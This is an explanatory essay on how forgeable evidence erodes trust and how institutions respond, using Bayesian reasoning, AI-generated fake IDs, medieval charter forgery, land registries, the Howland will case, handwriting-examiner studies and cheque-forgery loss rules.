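# How institutions restore trust when a kind of evidence becomes easy to forge

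## What it means for evidence to become forgeable

Courts, banks, auditors and governments base many of their decisions on evidence that others supply. A borrower supplies bank statements, a litigant produces a contract, and a manufacturer submits test results. Whoever supplies the item usually gains if the institution accepts it, so its value as evidence depends on how hard it would have been to fake. *Forgeable evidence* is evidence that an interested party can fake convincingly at a cost lower than their gain if it is accepted. The same kind of item can therefore be safe when little is at stake and forgeable when a lot is. It can also become forgeable after decades of being safe, as photographs did.

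The effort needed to forge a document can drop quickly. *The Confessions of an AI Fraud Kingpin* (Cox, 2026) reports that Yuriy Nazarenko, a Ukrainian developer, used to make fake passport scans by hand in Photoshop, and a single good one took up to a week. He then automated the work, added generative AI and sold the results for $15 each through a website called OnlyFake. Reporters who tried the site for 404 Media's *Inside the Underground Site Where ‘Neural Networks’ Churn Out Fake IDs* got their documents almost instantly and used one to pass the identity check at OKX, a cryptocurrency exchange. Lenders face a similar problem. In *Fraudsters can now fake a loan estimate with AI, attorney warns* (Sexton, 2026), a lawyer warns that a convincing bank statement now takes seconds to fake.

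### Why a document persuades

A document, image or test result is persuasive evidence for a claim because it is more likely to exist if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a lender wants to know whether an applicant earns the salary stated on the application form, and initially thinks the claim is equally likely to be true or false. Of the applicants who do earn the stated salary, 90% can produce a matching bank statement, compared with 1% of those who don't. Out of 1,000 honest applicants and 1,000 dishonest ones, the lender will see 900 true statements and 10 false ones, so 98.9% of the applicants who present a statement (900 of 910) are telling the truth.

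If forgery becomes easy and 45% of the dishonest applicants submit a statement, the lender receives the same 900 true statements as before, plus 450 false ones. Its confidence in any one statement falls to 900 in 1,350, or 66.7%, even though the honest applicants' statements are as accurate as before.

The general rule is Bayes's theorem, written in odds:

$$\text{odds after seeing the item} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{\text{chance of seeing it if the claim is true}}{\text{chance of seeing it if the claim is false}}$$

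The fraction on the right is the *likelihood ratio*, which falls from 90 to 2 in the example. Confidence also depends on the starting odds. If only one applicant in ten were honest, the same fall would reduce confidence from 90.9% to 18.2%. Likelihood ratios are now a common measure of the relevance of trial evidence, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism*, although the wider effort to quantify legal proof remains controversial.

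The ratio falls almost entirely because its denominator rises. Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, a paper about false positives in science, point out that the numerator is usually close to 1 already, since genuine items mostly look genuine. Once the denominator rises to match it, the ratio is 1 and the item provides no evidence, however polished it looks. Having more items doesn't help much if they share an origin. Two independent statements with a ratio of 2 each would bring the lender's confidence back up to 80%. But if anyone who can forge one statement can just as easily forge two, the second adds nothing and confidence stays at 66.7%.

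The damage fakes do therefore depends on how far the bottom number rises, and philosophers disagree about that. Don Fallis, in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020), argued that realistic AI-made videos reduce the amount of information that videos in general carry. Fallis compared videos to the colouring of the venomous coral snake, which is a weaker warning where harmless king snakes share it. Atencia-Linares (2022), in *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves*, replied that false positives may well become more common while the threat stays negligible. Both positions fit the arithmetic. If the lender's 1% had risen to 2%, forgeries would have doubled and confidence would still be 97.8%.

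Whether the figure ends up at 2% or 45% depends on the propensity of convincing fakes to turn up, which depends on motive as well as means. *Real Fakes*, a paper on the epistemology of online misinformation, favors this explanation over the number of fakes already in circulation and the mere ability to make them, partly because a society of perfectly honest people could own perfect forging tools and still trust its documents. Cheaper tools matter because they give people who are not perfectly honest more reason to forge. The lender's 45% is, in effect, the share of dishonest applicants for whom forging is worth the trouble.

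### When forging pays

For a forger who weighs money against risk, forging pays if

$$(\text{chance of acceptance} \times \text{gain}) - (\text{chance of being caught} \times \text{penalty}) > \text{cost}$$

In this example, the gain is 500 and the penalty is 1,000, and we assume for now that the institution catches and punishes every forger whose document it does not accept.

| Chance of acceptance | Cost of forging | Expected gain | Expected penalty | Net result for the forger |
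|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1,000 | 400 | 200 | −800 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 400 | 200 | +190 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 150 | 700 | −560 |

When a forgery costs 1,000, no sensible person makes one, even though four fakes in five would be accepted. The institution may believe that its clerks are good at spotting fakes, when the high cost of forging is what has protected it. If the cost falls to 10, the same clerks are no longer good enough. Forging becomes unprofitable again if the institution cuts the share of fakes it accepts to three in ten.

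That last row depends heavily on the assumption about punishment. Many institutions just reject a doubtful document. With no penalty, a forger with a 0.3 chance of acceptance expects to gain 140 per attempt. One who can keep trying will need between three and four attempts on average, at a total cost of about 33, to collect 500. The stricter check deters forgers only if the chance of being caught and punished is above 14%.

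An institution can change each part of the forger's calculation. It can make forging harder, for instance by requiring a material or a secret that forgers lack. It can check more, so that forgeries are less likely to be accepted. It can raise the penalty, or it can stop relying on that kind of evidence, which leaves nothing to gain from forging it.

A forger may serve far less than the maximum sentence. Nazarenko's site produced more than 10,000 fake identity documents, and the charge carried a maximum of 15 years in prison, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York's *Creator Of “OnlyFake” Charged And Pleads Guilty*. Nazarenko agreed to forfeit $1.2 million. At sentencing, the judge called the year already spent in jail sufficient, as reported in Law360's *'OnlyFake' Website Creator Headed Home After Year In Jail*. Nazarenko was the seller, though, and what matters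 to a customer deciding whether to upload a $15 scan is their own chance of being caught.

Freelancer.com, an online marketplace for short-term work, provides good data on what happens when people stop relying on a kind of evidence. Applicants there write a cover letter for each job. Before AI tools arrived, tailoring a letter to the job took effort, and a tailored letter predicted who would be hired. In April 2023 the site gave some members a button that wrote a tailored letter for them, and employers could not see who had used it. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studies more than five million letters from before and after the change. A machine-written letter affects the likelihood ratio as a forgery would, even though it isn't one, because weaker applicants can now produce letters that only keen ones used to write.

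The correlation between tailoring and a callback (an employer opening a private conversation with the applicant) fell by 52%. It fell for letters written with and without the tool. Employers relied more on the platform's reputation score, which summarises past work and is harder to fake, and its correlation with callbacks rose by 22%. This puts newcomers at a disadvantage because they have no past work to show.

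It is unclear how much harm this does. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) used data from the same site and found that employers had been willing to pay more for workers who customised their applications, but later were not. The paper also simulated a market where written applications reveal nothing. In that simulation, the ablest fifth of workers were hired 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring or wages in the first five months or so after the launch. Both results can be right, because a market can fill the same number of jobs at the same pay with less suitable people.

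### False documents, misleading ones and disbelieved ones

So far the only danger has been the false document, such as a payslip from an employer who does not exist or a passport for an invented person. The defence is *authentication*, showing that an item is what the person presenting it says it is. This often relies on *provenance*, the record of where an item came from, who has held it and how it has changed.

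An accurate document can still mislead if it records something other than what the reader needs to know. Suppose a loan applicant borrows 20,000 from a friend on Thursday, prints a bank statement on Friday and returns the money on Monday. The bank issued the statement and every figure on it is correct, but it shows what was in the account on Friday, and the lender wanted to know what the applicant owns. Neither paper that is harder to forge nor a call to the bank to confirm the balance would reveal the friend's loan.

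Test results can fail in the same way. Kamitani and Shirakawa give the example of Clever Hans, a horse that became famous in the early twentieth century for seeming to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. The answers were right and nobody had forged anything, but the horse was responding to unconscious movements by the person asking the questions. Finding this out required checking whether the horse still answered correctly without those cues.

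The opposite mistake is to reject genuine evidence. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron gave the name *liar's dividend* to the advantage a person gains by dismissing genuine evidence as fake once people know that fakes are common. The idea appeared earlier in a 1985 magazine piece, reprinted in Reason's *Before People Fretted About Fake Videos, People Fretted About Fake Photographs*, in which an imaginary lawyer asks a judge to exclude a photograph purely because it could be a fake.

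Such an objection takes almost no effort to make, but answering it can be expensive. In *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof*, a study of evidence at the International Criminal Court, Dashti (2026) writes that a proper forensic answer may need original files, devices, platform records, specialist software and expert testimony. The objection can be useful even if it doesn't persuade the judges, because the objector may want only delay and expense.

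An institution that tightens its checks to keep out false documents will also turn away some genuine ones, so reducing one kind of error increases the other. The people it turns away will often be those with the least paperwork.

### Hashes and digital signatures

Two tools from cryptography can make some kinds of forgery much harder. One is a *hash*, a short fingerprint of a file that changes if the file changes. With SHA-256, a widely used method, the word "hello" gives a string of 64 characters beginning 2cf24dba. The string for "Hello" begins 185f8db3 and has no visible relation to the first. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file that matches a given fingerprint.

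Publishing a hash early fixes the contents of a file without revealing them. An analyst who wants credit for a forecast, but doesn't want rivals to read it, can publish the hash on Monday and the forecast itself on Friday, and anyone can then recompute the hash and compare. (If the forecast is only "yes" or "no", a rival can hash both words and see which one fits, so the analyst should add some random text before hashing.)

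A *digital signature* is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone can check. In a version small enough to do by hand, a university announces two public numbers, 33 and 3, and keeps a third number, 7, secret. To sign a degree certificate whose hash is 4, it multiplies seven 4s together and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature. An employer multiplies three 16s together, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, which matches the certificate. If a graduate changes the grade and the hash becomes 5, the signature no longer matches. Real keys of this type have six hundred digits or more, because anyone who can split the public number into its prime factors (here 3 and 11) can work out the secret.

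Both tools protect an item only from the moment somebody applies them. As Dashti notes, a hash and a careful custody record can show that a file has not changed since an investigator collected it, but not that the file was authentic when it was made. A signature likewise shows only that someone with the key signed those exact contents. If the university's clerk takes a bribe, or a thief copies the key, a false certificate will pass every check.

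Widespread signing also makes unsigned items less credible. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example in which nine in ten genuine recordings are signed and 30% of all recordings are fabricated. An unsigned recording is then only 69% credible, even with a strong detector, because most genuine recordings would have been signed. This inference is sound where signing is easy and nearly universal, but it is much weaker for a recording made by a witness in a war zone with an ordinary phone. Dashti argues that a missing credential should not disqualify such evidence.

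### Claims about AI systems

Claims about AI systems raise the same problem because the party that benefits when a claim is accepted usually also produces the evidence for it. A *developer*, the company or group that trains an AI model, typically describes how it trained the model, reports the model's test scores, and controls the records behind both. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most outside assessments rely on public information, which rarely shows the exact conditions of a test or whether someone softened or withheld a bad result. When a developer gives assessors more access, it can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment.

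This leaves an outsider in a worse position than the lender, who can at least ask a bank whether a statement is real, though it is not evidence that any particular developer has faked anything. To know how much weight to give a good safety result, the outsider would need to estimate how often such a result would appear if the system were unsafe, and the developer has most of the information needed to do that.

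## Medieval charters and copies held by a third party

A charter was a sheet of parchment recording a grant of land or rights. The recipient kept the sheet, and by the time anyone disputed it, the person who made the grant might be long dead. An English judge who doubted a charter in 1150 therefore often had nobody to ask. Over the following centuries, courts, kings and notaries dealt with this mainly by keeping copies where the parties could not reach them.

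### Why monks forged charters

In the eleventh century a donor might transfer land by handing over a knife or a piece of turf in front of witnesses, who remembered the transfer. The historian Michael Clanchy, in *Tenacious Letters*, describes a broken knife at Durham Cathedral that records the gift of a chapel, with a parchment label on its handle. Such objects had one advantage over writing. People could adapt the story attached to them as circumstances changed, whereas a charter read aloud in court might turn out not to mention the right in dispute.

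Royal courts still came to want written evidence. In the late thirteenth century Edward I's attorneys challenged lords to show by what warrant they held their privileges, and accepted only documents as proof. One earl supposedly produced a rusty sword instead, which his ancestor had carried at the Norman Conquest. Many early grants had never been recorded in a charter, so the practical alternative was to forge one. Clanchy notes that the abbot of Chertsey did so successfully. In 1290 the Crown partly gave way with a statute that let lords keep a privilege without a charter if they could show unbroken use since 1189. Those lords no longer had anything to gain from forgery.

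Clanchy's *From Memory to Written Record* (1979) made standard the view that medieval monks who forged documents were mostly updating the evidence for things they sincerely believed they owned. It places the peak of forgery in England in the century after 1066, when old monasteries had to convince Norman newcomers of their ancient rights.

*The evolution of forgery in the twelfth century* accepts this for the great abbeys but finds plenty of forgery at small, new religious houses that had no ancient past to defend. Breamore Priory, founded in Hampshire in the 1130s, hoped to receive the church at Whitsbury, but the church's owner became a monk at Reading Abbey and gave it to Reading. Breamore's canons forged a charter in which Henry I confirmed the church to them, and used it to obtain a genuine confirmation from Henry II. The king's scribes kept much of the forged text but left out a promise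 to confirm all future gifts, which authentic charters of Henry I do not contain. The forgery helped Breamore win the king's favour, so it never had to convince a court. In 1164 Henry II asked Reading to let Breamore have the church in return for five pounds of incense a year.

The harm a forged charter does depends on the forger's motive. A court that accepts a forged charter for a right the abbey really held reaches a fair result by accident, but accepting a forgery like Breamore's takes property from someone with a better claim. A judge could not tell the two kinds of forgery apart by looking at the parchment.

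### Seals and how monks faked them

The usual protection against forgery was a seal, made by pressing an engraved metal stamp, called a matrix, into wax. A forger needed either a false matrix, which took skill in metalwork, or a genuine seal removed from another document. Seals also reassured people who could not read and might give little weight to a document alone. Some clergy dismissed even sealed documents. In a dispute at Canterbury in 1102, one side called the pope's letters "sheepskins blackened with ink" with a lump of lead attached.

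The monks of Westminster Abbey used both false seals and genuine ones on forged charters. British History Online lists 33 texts in the name of King Edward the Confessor among the abbey's early charters that show signs of later alteration or forgery, although scholars disagree about many of them. Much of the forgery dates from the 1130s to the 1150s, and some of it supported a campaign by the monk Osbert of Clare to have Edward declared a saint. The forgers had at least five false seal matrices, two for Edward and one each for William the Conqueror, Henry I and Stephen. They attached a real seal of Henry I to at least one forgery. One scribe even gave his forgeries the thin parchment strip that held a folded royal letter shut on its way to the county court, although they would never be sent there.

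A large monastery had most of what it needed to forge a sealed charter, including trained scribes, genuine charters to copy and sometimes a goldsmith. Forging a seal could carry the death penalty, but the monks mostly copied the seals of dead kings, who could not dispute the forgeries. At St Albans, the abbot found an unfinished seal matrix on a monk's workbench and dismissed his prior over it.

Some forgers moved real seals to false charters. The wax would pass inspection because it was genuine, but nothing tied it to the charter's text. A digital signature depends on the exact contents of the file, so it would not be valid if moved to a different file.

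### Copies out of the forger's reach

To make a chirograph, a clerk wrote the same agreement twice on one sheet, wrote a word such as *chirographum* in large letters between the two texts, and cut through the word, often along a wavy or toothed line. Each party took one half. If they later disagreed, they could put the halves together to see whether the edges and the severed letters matched. A forger who wrote a new version on fresh parchment would have to match the cut edge of the other party's half. If someone instead scraped off and changed a few words on a genuine half, comparing the two texts would reveal the change.

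This worked as long as both halves survived and at least one party was honest. If one party lost their half, or claimed to have lost it, the other had nothing to compare theirs with. If the halves fitted but the wording differed, a court might struggle to decide which half someone had altered.

In 1195 the English royal court began keeping a third copy of fines, which were agreements that ended lawsuits over property. The clerk wrote this copy across the foot of the sheet, so historians call these copies "feet of fines". According to a note on an early example, the extra copy was for the treasurer to put in the treasury. If a litigant altered his own copy, it would no longer match his opponent's or the king's. Consulting the king's copy is an early form of *source confirmation*, which means directly asking whoever holds the original record, through a channel the interested party does not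 control.

Landowners found the court's copies so useful that, until 1833, they brought sham lawsuits just to get sales recorded. The copies up to 1509 fill 3,264 files, according to The National Archives' *Court of Common Pleas, General Eyres and Court of King's Bench*. A forger could bribe someone with access to the treasury or, more simply, impersonate the landowner in court, so that the clerk made three accurate copies of a fraudulent agreement. Parliament made such impersonation a capital crime in the 1620s.

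The king's own grants needed a different arrangement, since the king was a party to them. The Chancery, his writing office, copied outgoing documents onto parchment sheets stitched end to end into long rolls. Historians usually date the main series to around 1199, the start of King John's reign, as Carpenter explains in *Introduction to Rolls*. The roll of charters seems to have begun as a way of tracking the fees people paid for sealing, so its protection against forgery was largely a by-product. Anyone who forged a charter of John's now had to explain why it was missing from the roll, or get a false entry onto a stitched roll in royal custody.

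The rolls could not expose a false charter dated before they began, which gave forgers a reason to attribute their charters to an earlier king. The rolls could even make such a forgery more credible, because monasteries often asked kings to confirm their old charters, and the Chancery copied the old text into the new grant. If the old charter was false, the roll still accurately recorded that the king had confirmed it.

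In Italy, private individuals could get similar protection from a notary, a professional whose documents the courts accepted as proof. The notary entered a summary of each transaction in a register, then gave the parties a full version bearing his personal mark. The oldest surviving register, from Genoa, begins in 1154. A suspicious reader could ask to see the register, so a forger who imitated the notary's handwriting and mark would also need a matching entry there. The register held dated entries for many unrelated clients, with little room to add one later. When a notary died, a successor could take over his registers and issue new copies from them. Clanchy thinks northern Europeans would have been wiser to do the same than to keep sealing everything. Still, the notary's clients paid his fees, and a corrupt notary could make a false entry that looked exactly like a true one.

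None of these copies solved the problem of withdrawing a document issued by mistake. At Sopley, near Breamore, a knight called Orricus claimed the right to choose who received the local church. Bishop Henry of Winchester believed him and gave Breamore a genuine charter for it. A church assembly later found that the church belonged to Christchurch Priory and cancelled the charter, but it apparently survived, and years later the bishop had to write a letter discrediting it. The dispute ended in the early 1170s with Breamore receiving forty pounds of wax a year. Its prior had to swear not to reopen the case and to hand over the documents that supported the claim.

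### Testing old documents

An official archive cannot help verify a document older than the archive. The most influential forgery of such a document was the Donation of Constantine, in which that fourth-century emperor supposedly gave the pope authority over the western half of his empire. Someone wrote it in the eighth or ninth century, and popes later used it in disputes with secular rulers.

In 1440 the Italian scholar Lorenzo Valla showed that the Donation of Constantine could not be a genuine fourth-century document. He was not neutral, since he worked for Alfonso of Aragon, who was fighting over Naples against a claimant the pope supported, but other scholars could check his arguments. The text lists "satraps" among Rome's leading men, although this was a Persian title. It also treats Constantinople as a major seat of the Church before the city had that name or status. Valla also asked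 why no coin or chronicle of the period showed a pope ruling the West. He had no original parchment to examine, but he did not need one because the forger, writing centuries later, knew less about the fourth century than he did.

Medieval forgeries also undermined the credibility of genuine texts, as *Perpetration, Detection, and Prevention of Forgeries* (2022) notes. By the seventeenth century, religious orders were disputing which charters to trust. Daniel Papebroch, a Jesuit who edited the lives of saints, published rules for detecting false charters in 1675. He had found so many forgeries in the names of early Frankish kings that he thought a charter deserved less trust the older it claimed to be. This principle would have excluded many forgeries, but also nearly all the genuine early charters. Many of the charters under suspicion belonged to Benedictine monasteries.

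The Benedictine scholar Jean Mabillon replied in 1681 with *De re diplomatica*, which founded diplomatics, the study of historical documents. Mabillon compared the writing material, handwriting, spelling, royal titles, dates, witnesses and seals of charters from many archives to establish what was normal in each period. He argued that a reader should judge a doubtful charter on all of these together, because honest scribes also made mistakes and one oddity proved little. He also printed engravings of the handwriting so that readers could compare it themselves. Papebroch wrote to him to concede the argument.

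Checking many features is more informative than checking one because a forger may get some right and others wrong. The scribe who forged Breamore's charter of Henry I probably had real ones to copy. The forgery's size and shape are convincing, but its capital M has awkward strokes that the king's scribes did not use.

Historians used the same approach to expose Westminster's forgers. They compared the handwriting of supposed eleventh-century royal documents with that of charters the abbey's own abbots had issued in the twelfth century, and found that the same scribes had written both. The most prolific forger also ruled guidelines on his parchment, which royal scribes rarely did for such documents, and used reddish-brown wax where white was usual. The evidence is strong, but historians did not assemble it until the twentieth century, about 800 years too late to help the people the abbey had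 used the charters against.

### Registers that prove ownership

A house buyer needs to know before paying whether the deeds are genuine. Until the nineteenth century, a buyer's lawyer in England or its colonies normally had to read back through the deeds that had transferred the property from one owner to the next. One forged deed could leave the buyer with nothing, because sellers cannot pass on land they do not own. At the next sale, another lawyer had to do the same work again.

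Robert Torrens, a politician and former customs official in South Australia, persuaded the colony to adopt a different system in 1858. A government office would keep a register of land, and the person named in it would be the owner. A deed would transfer nothing until the registrar had entered the change. Old deeds no longer mattered, so buyers could rely on the current entry without investigating how the seller had come to own the property.

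A forger therefore had to deceive the registrar. If the forger succeeded, the true owner could be worse off than under the old law. A forged deed had transferred nothing, so the owner kept the land and the deceived buyer lost the money. Under Torrens's system, an innocent buyer who gets onto the register generally keeps the land, and the former owner receives money from a compensation fund, which Torrens paid for with a small charge on registrations. This is a *loss rule*, which decides who pays when an institution accepts a forgery. It spreads the financial loss across everyone who uses the register, but an owner can still lose a family home through no fault of their own.

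England and Wales have their own version, in which the registry can correct some mistakes and the state compensates people who suffer a loss. Fraud appears to be rare. In 2024–25 the registry identified 86 fraudulent applications out of 4,429,092, or about one in 51,500, according to HM Land Registry's *The true picture of property fraud in England and Wales* (2025). The registry made four payments for fraud and forgery, totalling £398,964.

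The figure rose the following year. HM Land Registry's *Annual Report 2025-26* (2026) lists five such payments, totalling £932,886 including costs. The largest was £580,183 for a forged transfer of an entire property. Fraud accounted for less than 1% of the 775 claims paid but 38% of the money, because most of the other claims concerned small administrative errors. The fraud payments came to about 20p for each of the year's 4.6 million applications.

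That is cheap, but it doesn't fully measure fraud. The 86 applications are only the ones the registry identified, and any it missed will look like ordinary entries until somebody complains. Compensation can also arrive years after the crime. The registry received nine new fraud claims worth £6.0 million in 2025–26, although it often settles claims for much less than their recorded value. Two earlier fraud claims worth £985,000 ended with no payment.

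A criminal can commit property fraud by impersonating the registered owner, as impostors once did in the royal court, without forging an ancient deed. Convincing identity documents have also become much cheaper. HM Land Registry describes an attempt to transfer a £360,000 bungalow that failed because the owners had signed up for email alerts. They visited and found the locks changed and a "For Sale" sign outside. In another case, an owner who lived elsewhere told the registry that they had never applied for the £200,000 mortgage it was about to register.

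In both cases the owner exposed the fraud, and the email alerts go only to people who sign up for them. Owners who want more protection can apply for a restriction that requires additional checks before anyone, including the owner, can sell or mortgage the property.

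## Handwritten signatures and the rules on who bears the loss

Most private agreements never reached a royal roll or a notary's register, and in seventeenth-century England people often did not write them down. If a man claimed that his neighbour had promised to sell him a field, he could bring witnesses who swore they had heard the promise. Neither man could testify, because both had an interest in the result, so the neighbour could not deny the promise under oath. A claimant who found two witnesses willing to lie therefore had a decent chance of winning the case.

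### Requiring a signature

Parliament responded in 1677 with the Statute of Frauds, which opens by describing frauds "commonly endeavoured to be upheld by perjury". Courts would no longer enforce certain contracts without a written record signed by the person being sued or their agent. These included sales of land, promises to pay someone else's debt and agreements that would take more than a year to carry out. A claimant could no longer win with false witnesses alone and would have to forge a signature as well.

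The statute also hurt honest people who had relied on a spoken promise. Someone who had agreed to sell a field could now back out by pointing to the missing signature. Courts soon made exceptions, such as when the buyer had already moved onto the land, because otherwise the statute would have helped people cheat. England repealed most of the contract rules in 1954, by which time the parties could testify and face cross-examination. American states still have their own versions.

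Wills needed more protection because the person who supposedly signed is dead by the time anyone checks. The 1677 statute required at least three witnesses for a will that left land. Since 1837, English law has required two for almost any will. Both must be present when the person signs or confirms the signature, and must then sign the will themselves. A forger must therefore either imitate three signatures and hope that neither witness is alive to deny signing, or recruit two accomplices who might later confess. The law also cancels any gift to a witness, so the forger can't use the will to pay the accomplices.

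Requiring two witnesses to a will gives the court two more people to ask about the signature, though it doesn't make the handwriting harder to copy. The requirement also means that courts sometimes reject a will that everyone believes is genuine, because a witness signed at the wrong moment.

### The Howland will

Sylvia Ann Howland, from a rich Massachusetts whaling family, died in 1865 and left about $2 million. Her will put roughly half of it in trust for her niece, Hetty Robinson. Robinson then produced an earlier will that left her everything. An extra page with it, in Robinson's handwriting but bearing Howland's signature, cancelled all other wills, including later ones. According to the Federal Judicial Center's *Associate Justice Nathan Clifford, Robinson v. Mandell (1868)*, Robinson said the two women had agreed to leave each other all their property. The executor, Thomas Mandell,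 replied that someone had traced the signature on the extra page from the genuine one on the earlier will.

The signature was suspicious because it matched too well. People's signatures vary a little each time, so two that coincide in every stroke may have a common source. To show how unlikely such a match was by chance, the defence called Benjamin Peirce, a mathematician at Harvard, and his son Charles, later a famous philosopher.

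Charles examined enlarged photographs of 42 genuine signatures, each with 30 downstrokes. Comparing every pair of signatures (42 × 41 ÷ 2 = 861 pairs) gives 25,830 comparisons of individual strokes. He found that the strokes coincided in 5,325 of these, according to *The Witch of Wall Street and the Peirces* (2009), which quotes the published edition of his writings. That is 20.6%, or about six strokes in an average pair. All 30 downstrokes of the disputed signature coincided with those of the signature on the will.

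Benjamin Peirce treated each stroke as a separate event with a one-in-five chance of matching, and multiplied:

$$\left(\frac{1}{5}\right)^{30} \approx \frac{1}{931{,}000{,}000{,}000{,}000{,}000{,}000}$$

This is not the figure he gave in court, though. A quintillion below is a million million million.

| Basis of calculation | Match rate per stroke | Chance that all 30 match |
|---|---|---|
| One in five | 20.0% | 1 in 931 quintillion |
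| Charles's actual count | 20.6% | 1 in 375 quintillion |
| Testimony | 19.3% (implied) | 1 in 2,666 quintillion |

The testimony overstated the improbability about threefold based on Peirce's own rounded rate, and sevenfold based on his son's count. Peirce may have used a slightly different count of matches. This error matters much less than the assumption that allowed him to multiply the probabilities.

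Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if a match in one stroke doesn't make a match in the next more likely. In signatures it does, because writing larger than usual or in a hurry changes many strokes together. If the first few letters of two signatures line up, the following ones are more likely to line up too.

Even a small amount of this can change the answer enormously. Suppose, for illustration, that one pair in a hundred consists of signatures written minutes apart with the same pen, and that 90% of strokes match in those pairs and 19.9% in all others. Charles would still have found that 20.6% of strokes matched overall, but the chance that a randomly chosen pair matches in all 30 strokes would be about 1 in 2,400. If Howland really had signed the will and the extra page in one sitting, the relevant chance would be the one for pairs signed that way, 1 in 24.

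Benjamin Peirce tested his model by comparing the number of matching strokes in each pair of signatures with what independent strokes would produce, and the two patterns looked close. This is some evidence against a large group of nearly identical pairs. But 861 pairs, all made from the same 42 signatures, cannot show how often something happens in quintillions of cases.

I think the case for tracing still holds despite the bad arithmetic, because a tracing is much more likely than a genuine signature to match in every stroke. If half of careful tracings do so, compared with one genuine pair in 2,400, the likelihood ratio is 1,200. That is very strong evidence, but it falls far short of Peirce's claim that "so vast an improbability is practically an impossibility".

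The U.S. Circuit Court for the District of Massachusetts never decided whether the signature was genuine. It treated the dispute as a contract claim, so Robinson had to prove the agreement. A state law barred anyone suing an executor from testifying in their own favour about a contract with the person who had died. As in 1677, the law guarded against perjury by excluding the witness. Without Robinson's testimony there was too little evidence, and Justice Clifford dismissed the case.

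### How accurate handwriting experts are

Courts still hear from handwriting examiners, who mostly rely on trained judgment. *Bayesian Handwriting Evidence Evaluation using MANOVA via Fourier-Based Extracted Features* (2026), which proposes a statistical alternative, calls evaluating such evidence an open problem. A 1989 law review article argued that examiners might be no better than the jurors they were advising.

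Durina and Caligiuri (2016), in *Laypersons’ Performance in the Determination of Authorship*, asked professional examiners and untrained students to match 43 documents to their writers. The handwriting came from 52 people from one Brooklyn school who had all learned the same style. Examiners scored 98% on average and students 76%. The paper also gives error rates of 3% and 39%, but it counts mistakes twice and divides by the number of possible pairings. Dividing wrong matches by the number of answers gives about 2% and 23%, which fits the scores. Examiners clearly had a skill that the students lacked, but they knew that every document had a match in the set, which examiners don't know in real cases.

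Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues (2022) removed that help in *Accuracy and reliability of forensic handwriting comparisons*. They assigned 86 practising examiners 100 comparisons each, without saying how many were true matches. In each one, the examiner compared a questioned sample, usually half a page long, with up to five samples by one known writer. When the writers differed, the researchers had chosen people with similar handwriting, including ten pairs of twins.

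| Conclusion about the known writer | Same writer | Different writers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote it | 54.0% | 3.1% |
| Probably wrote it | 34.3% | 4.8% |
| No conclusion | 8.5% | 14.7% |
| Probably did not write it | 2.1% | 47.8% |
| Did not write it | 1.1% | 29.6% |

A definite "wrote it" conclusion was therefore about 17 times as likely when the person had written it as when they had not. It would raise a court's confidence from 50% to about 95%. This is useful evidence, but far weaker than odds in the quintillions.

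Error rates varied widely among the 86 examiners, and eight of them made more than half of the false identifications. Examiners who had less than two years of formal training, had taught themselves, or had testified before finishing their training gave more definite answers and made more errors. Years of experience had no clear link with accuracy. Confidence was also a poor guide, since examiners had rated most of the comparisons they wrongly called matches as easy or very easy.

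In *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates*, Kukucka (2022) objected that the 3.1% error rate counts "no conclusion" as a correct answer. Leaving those responses out raises the rate to 3.6%, and also counting a wrong "probably wrote it" as an error raises it to about 9%. In *Reply to Kukucka*, Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues (2022) answered that examiners use "probably" to convey weaker evidence, and that the original study had also reported the 3.6%. If jurors treat "probably" as a firm identification, the 9% figure is more useful for judging the risk of error.

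None of these figures is an error rate for forged signatures, because the study by Hicklin and colleagues included no signatures and nobody in it was trying to imitate anyone else's writing. Examiners have far less writing to work with in a signature, and a forger may have practised it. In real cases, however, a second examiner normally checks the first one's conclusion, which the study did not allow.

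### Who pays for a forged cheque

Banks can't have a trained examiner check every cheque. They have relied instead on a rule about who bears the loss from a forged signature, which goes back to *Price v. Neal*, a 1762 English case about bills of exchange. A bill of exchange is a written order for one person to pay another, and a cheque is one addressed to a bank.

John Price paid Neal the money due on two bills, written orders to pay that appeared to come from a man called Sutton. Neal had acquired both honestly. Price then learned that someone called Lee had forged Sutton's name, and sued Neal to get the money back, as Quimbee's *Price v. Neal* describes. Lord Mansfield, the judge, let Neal keep it. He reasoned that Price should have known Sutton's handwriting, and that the result was not unfair because Neal was innocent and had paid for the bills himself. The US Supreme Court later adopted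 the rule in an opinion published by Justia.

Lawyers have disagreed about the reason for the rule. Neal's lawyer blamed Price for failing to check, which Woodward's *The Law of Quasi Contracts* calls the negligence theory. But a careful payer deceived by a good forgery also bears the loss. A concern for certainty explains the rule better. *The Doctrine of Price v. Neal* (Aigler, 1926) describes an earlier case in which the judge refused to hear witnesses who doubted a signature, "from the danger to negotiable notes". People passed these notes from hand to hand almost like money, and would have been reluctant to accept them if they could be forced to repay when a forgery was discovered years later.

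In the United States, the rule is part of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that the states have adopted with some variations. A bank may take money from a customer's account only for payments the customer authorised. If the bank pays a cheque with a forged signature, it must normally return the money to the account. It can sue the forger, if the forger can be found, but it can't recover the money from someone who took the cheque in good faith and gave something of value for it.

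The customer also has a duty to read the bank statement and report forgeries promptly. Suppose a thief steals three blank cheques from a dentist and forges the dentist's signature. The thief uses the first cheque to buy a $4,000 camera from an honest dealer, and the bank pays the cheque on 5 March. On 31 March the bank sends a statement showing the payment, but the dentist does not read it until 1 June and reports the forgery that day. By then the bank has paid the other two cheques.

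| Bank pays | Amount | Who bears the loss | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 March | $4,000 | Bank | The dentist did not authorise the payment |
| 20 April | $6,000 | Bank | The dentist still had time to check the first statement |
| 15 May | $9,000 | Dentist | A prompt report would have warned the bank about this thief |

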